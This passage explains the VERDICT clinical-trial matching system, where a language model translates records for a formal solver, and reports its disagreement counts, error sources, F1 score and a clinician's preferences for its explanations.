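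VERDICT's guarantee covers only the steps after the translation, so if the language model misreads the record or a requirement, the solver will draw a valid conclusion from false information. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the official judgment for 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs. The researchers traced 10 of the 59 to errors in translation and 31 to the way the system filled gaps in the record. Even so, VERDICT had a higher F1 score (0.828) than the best system that decided in ordinary language (0.776).

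A language model also writes the final explanation from the solver's results. A clinician compared these explanations with those of two other systems and preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 comparisons, with five ties. The explanations were useful to this one reader, but they could still misstate what the solver did. A clinician who doubts an explanation can look up the formula, correct a value that the system assumed, and run the solver again.
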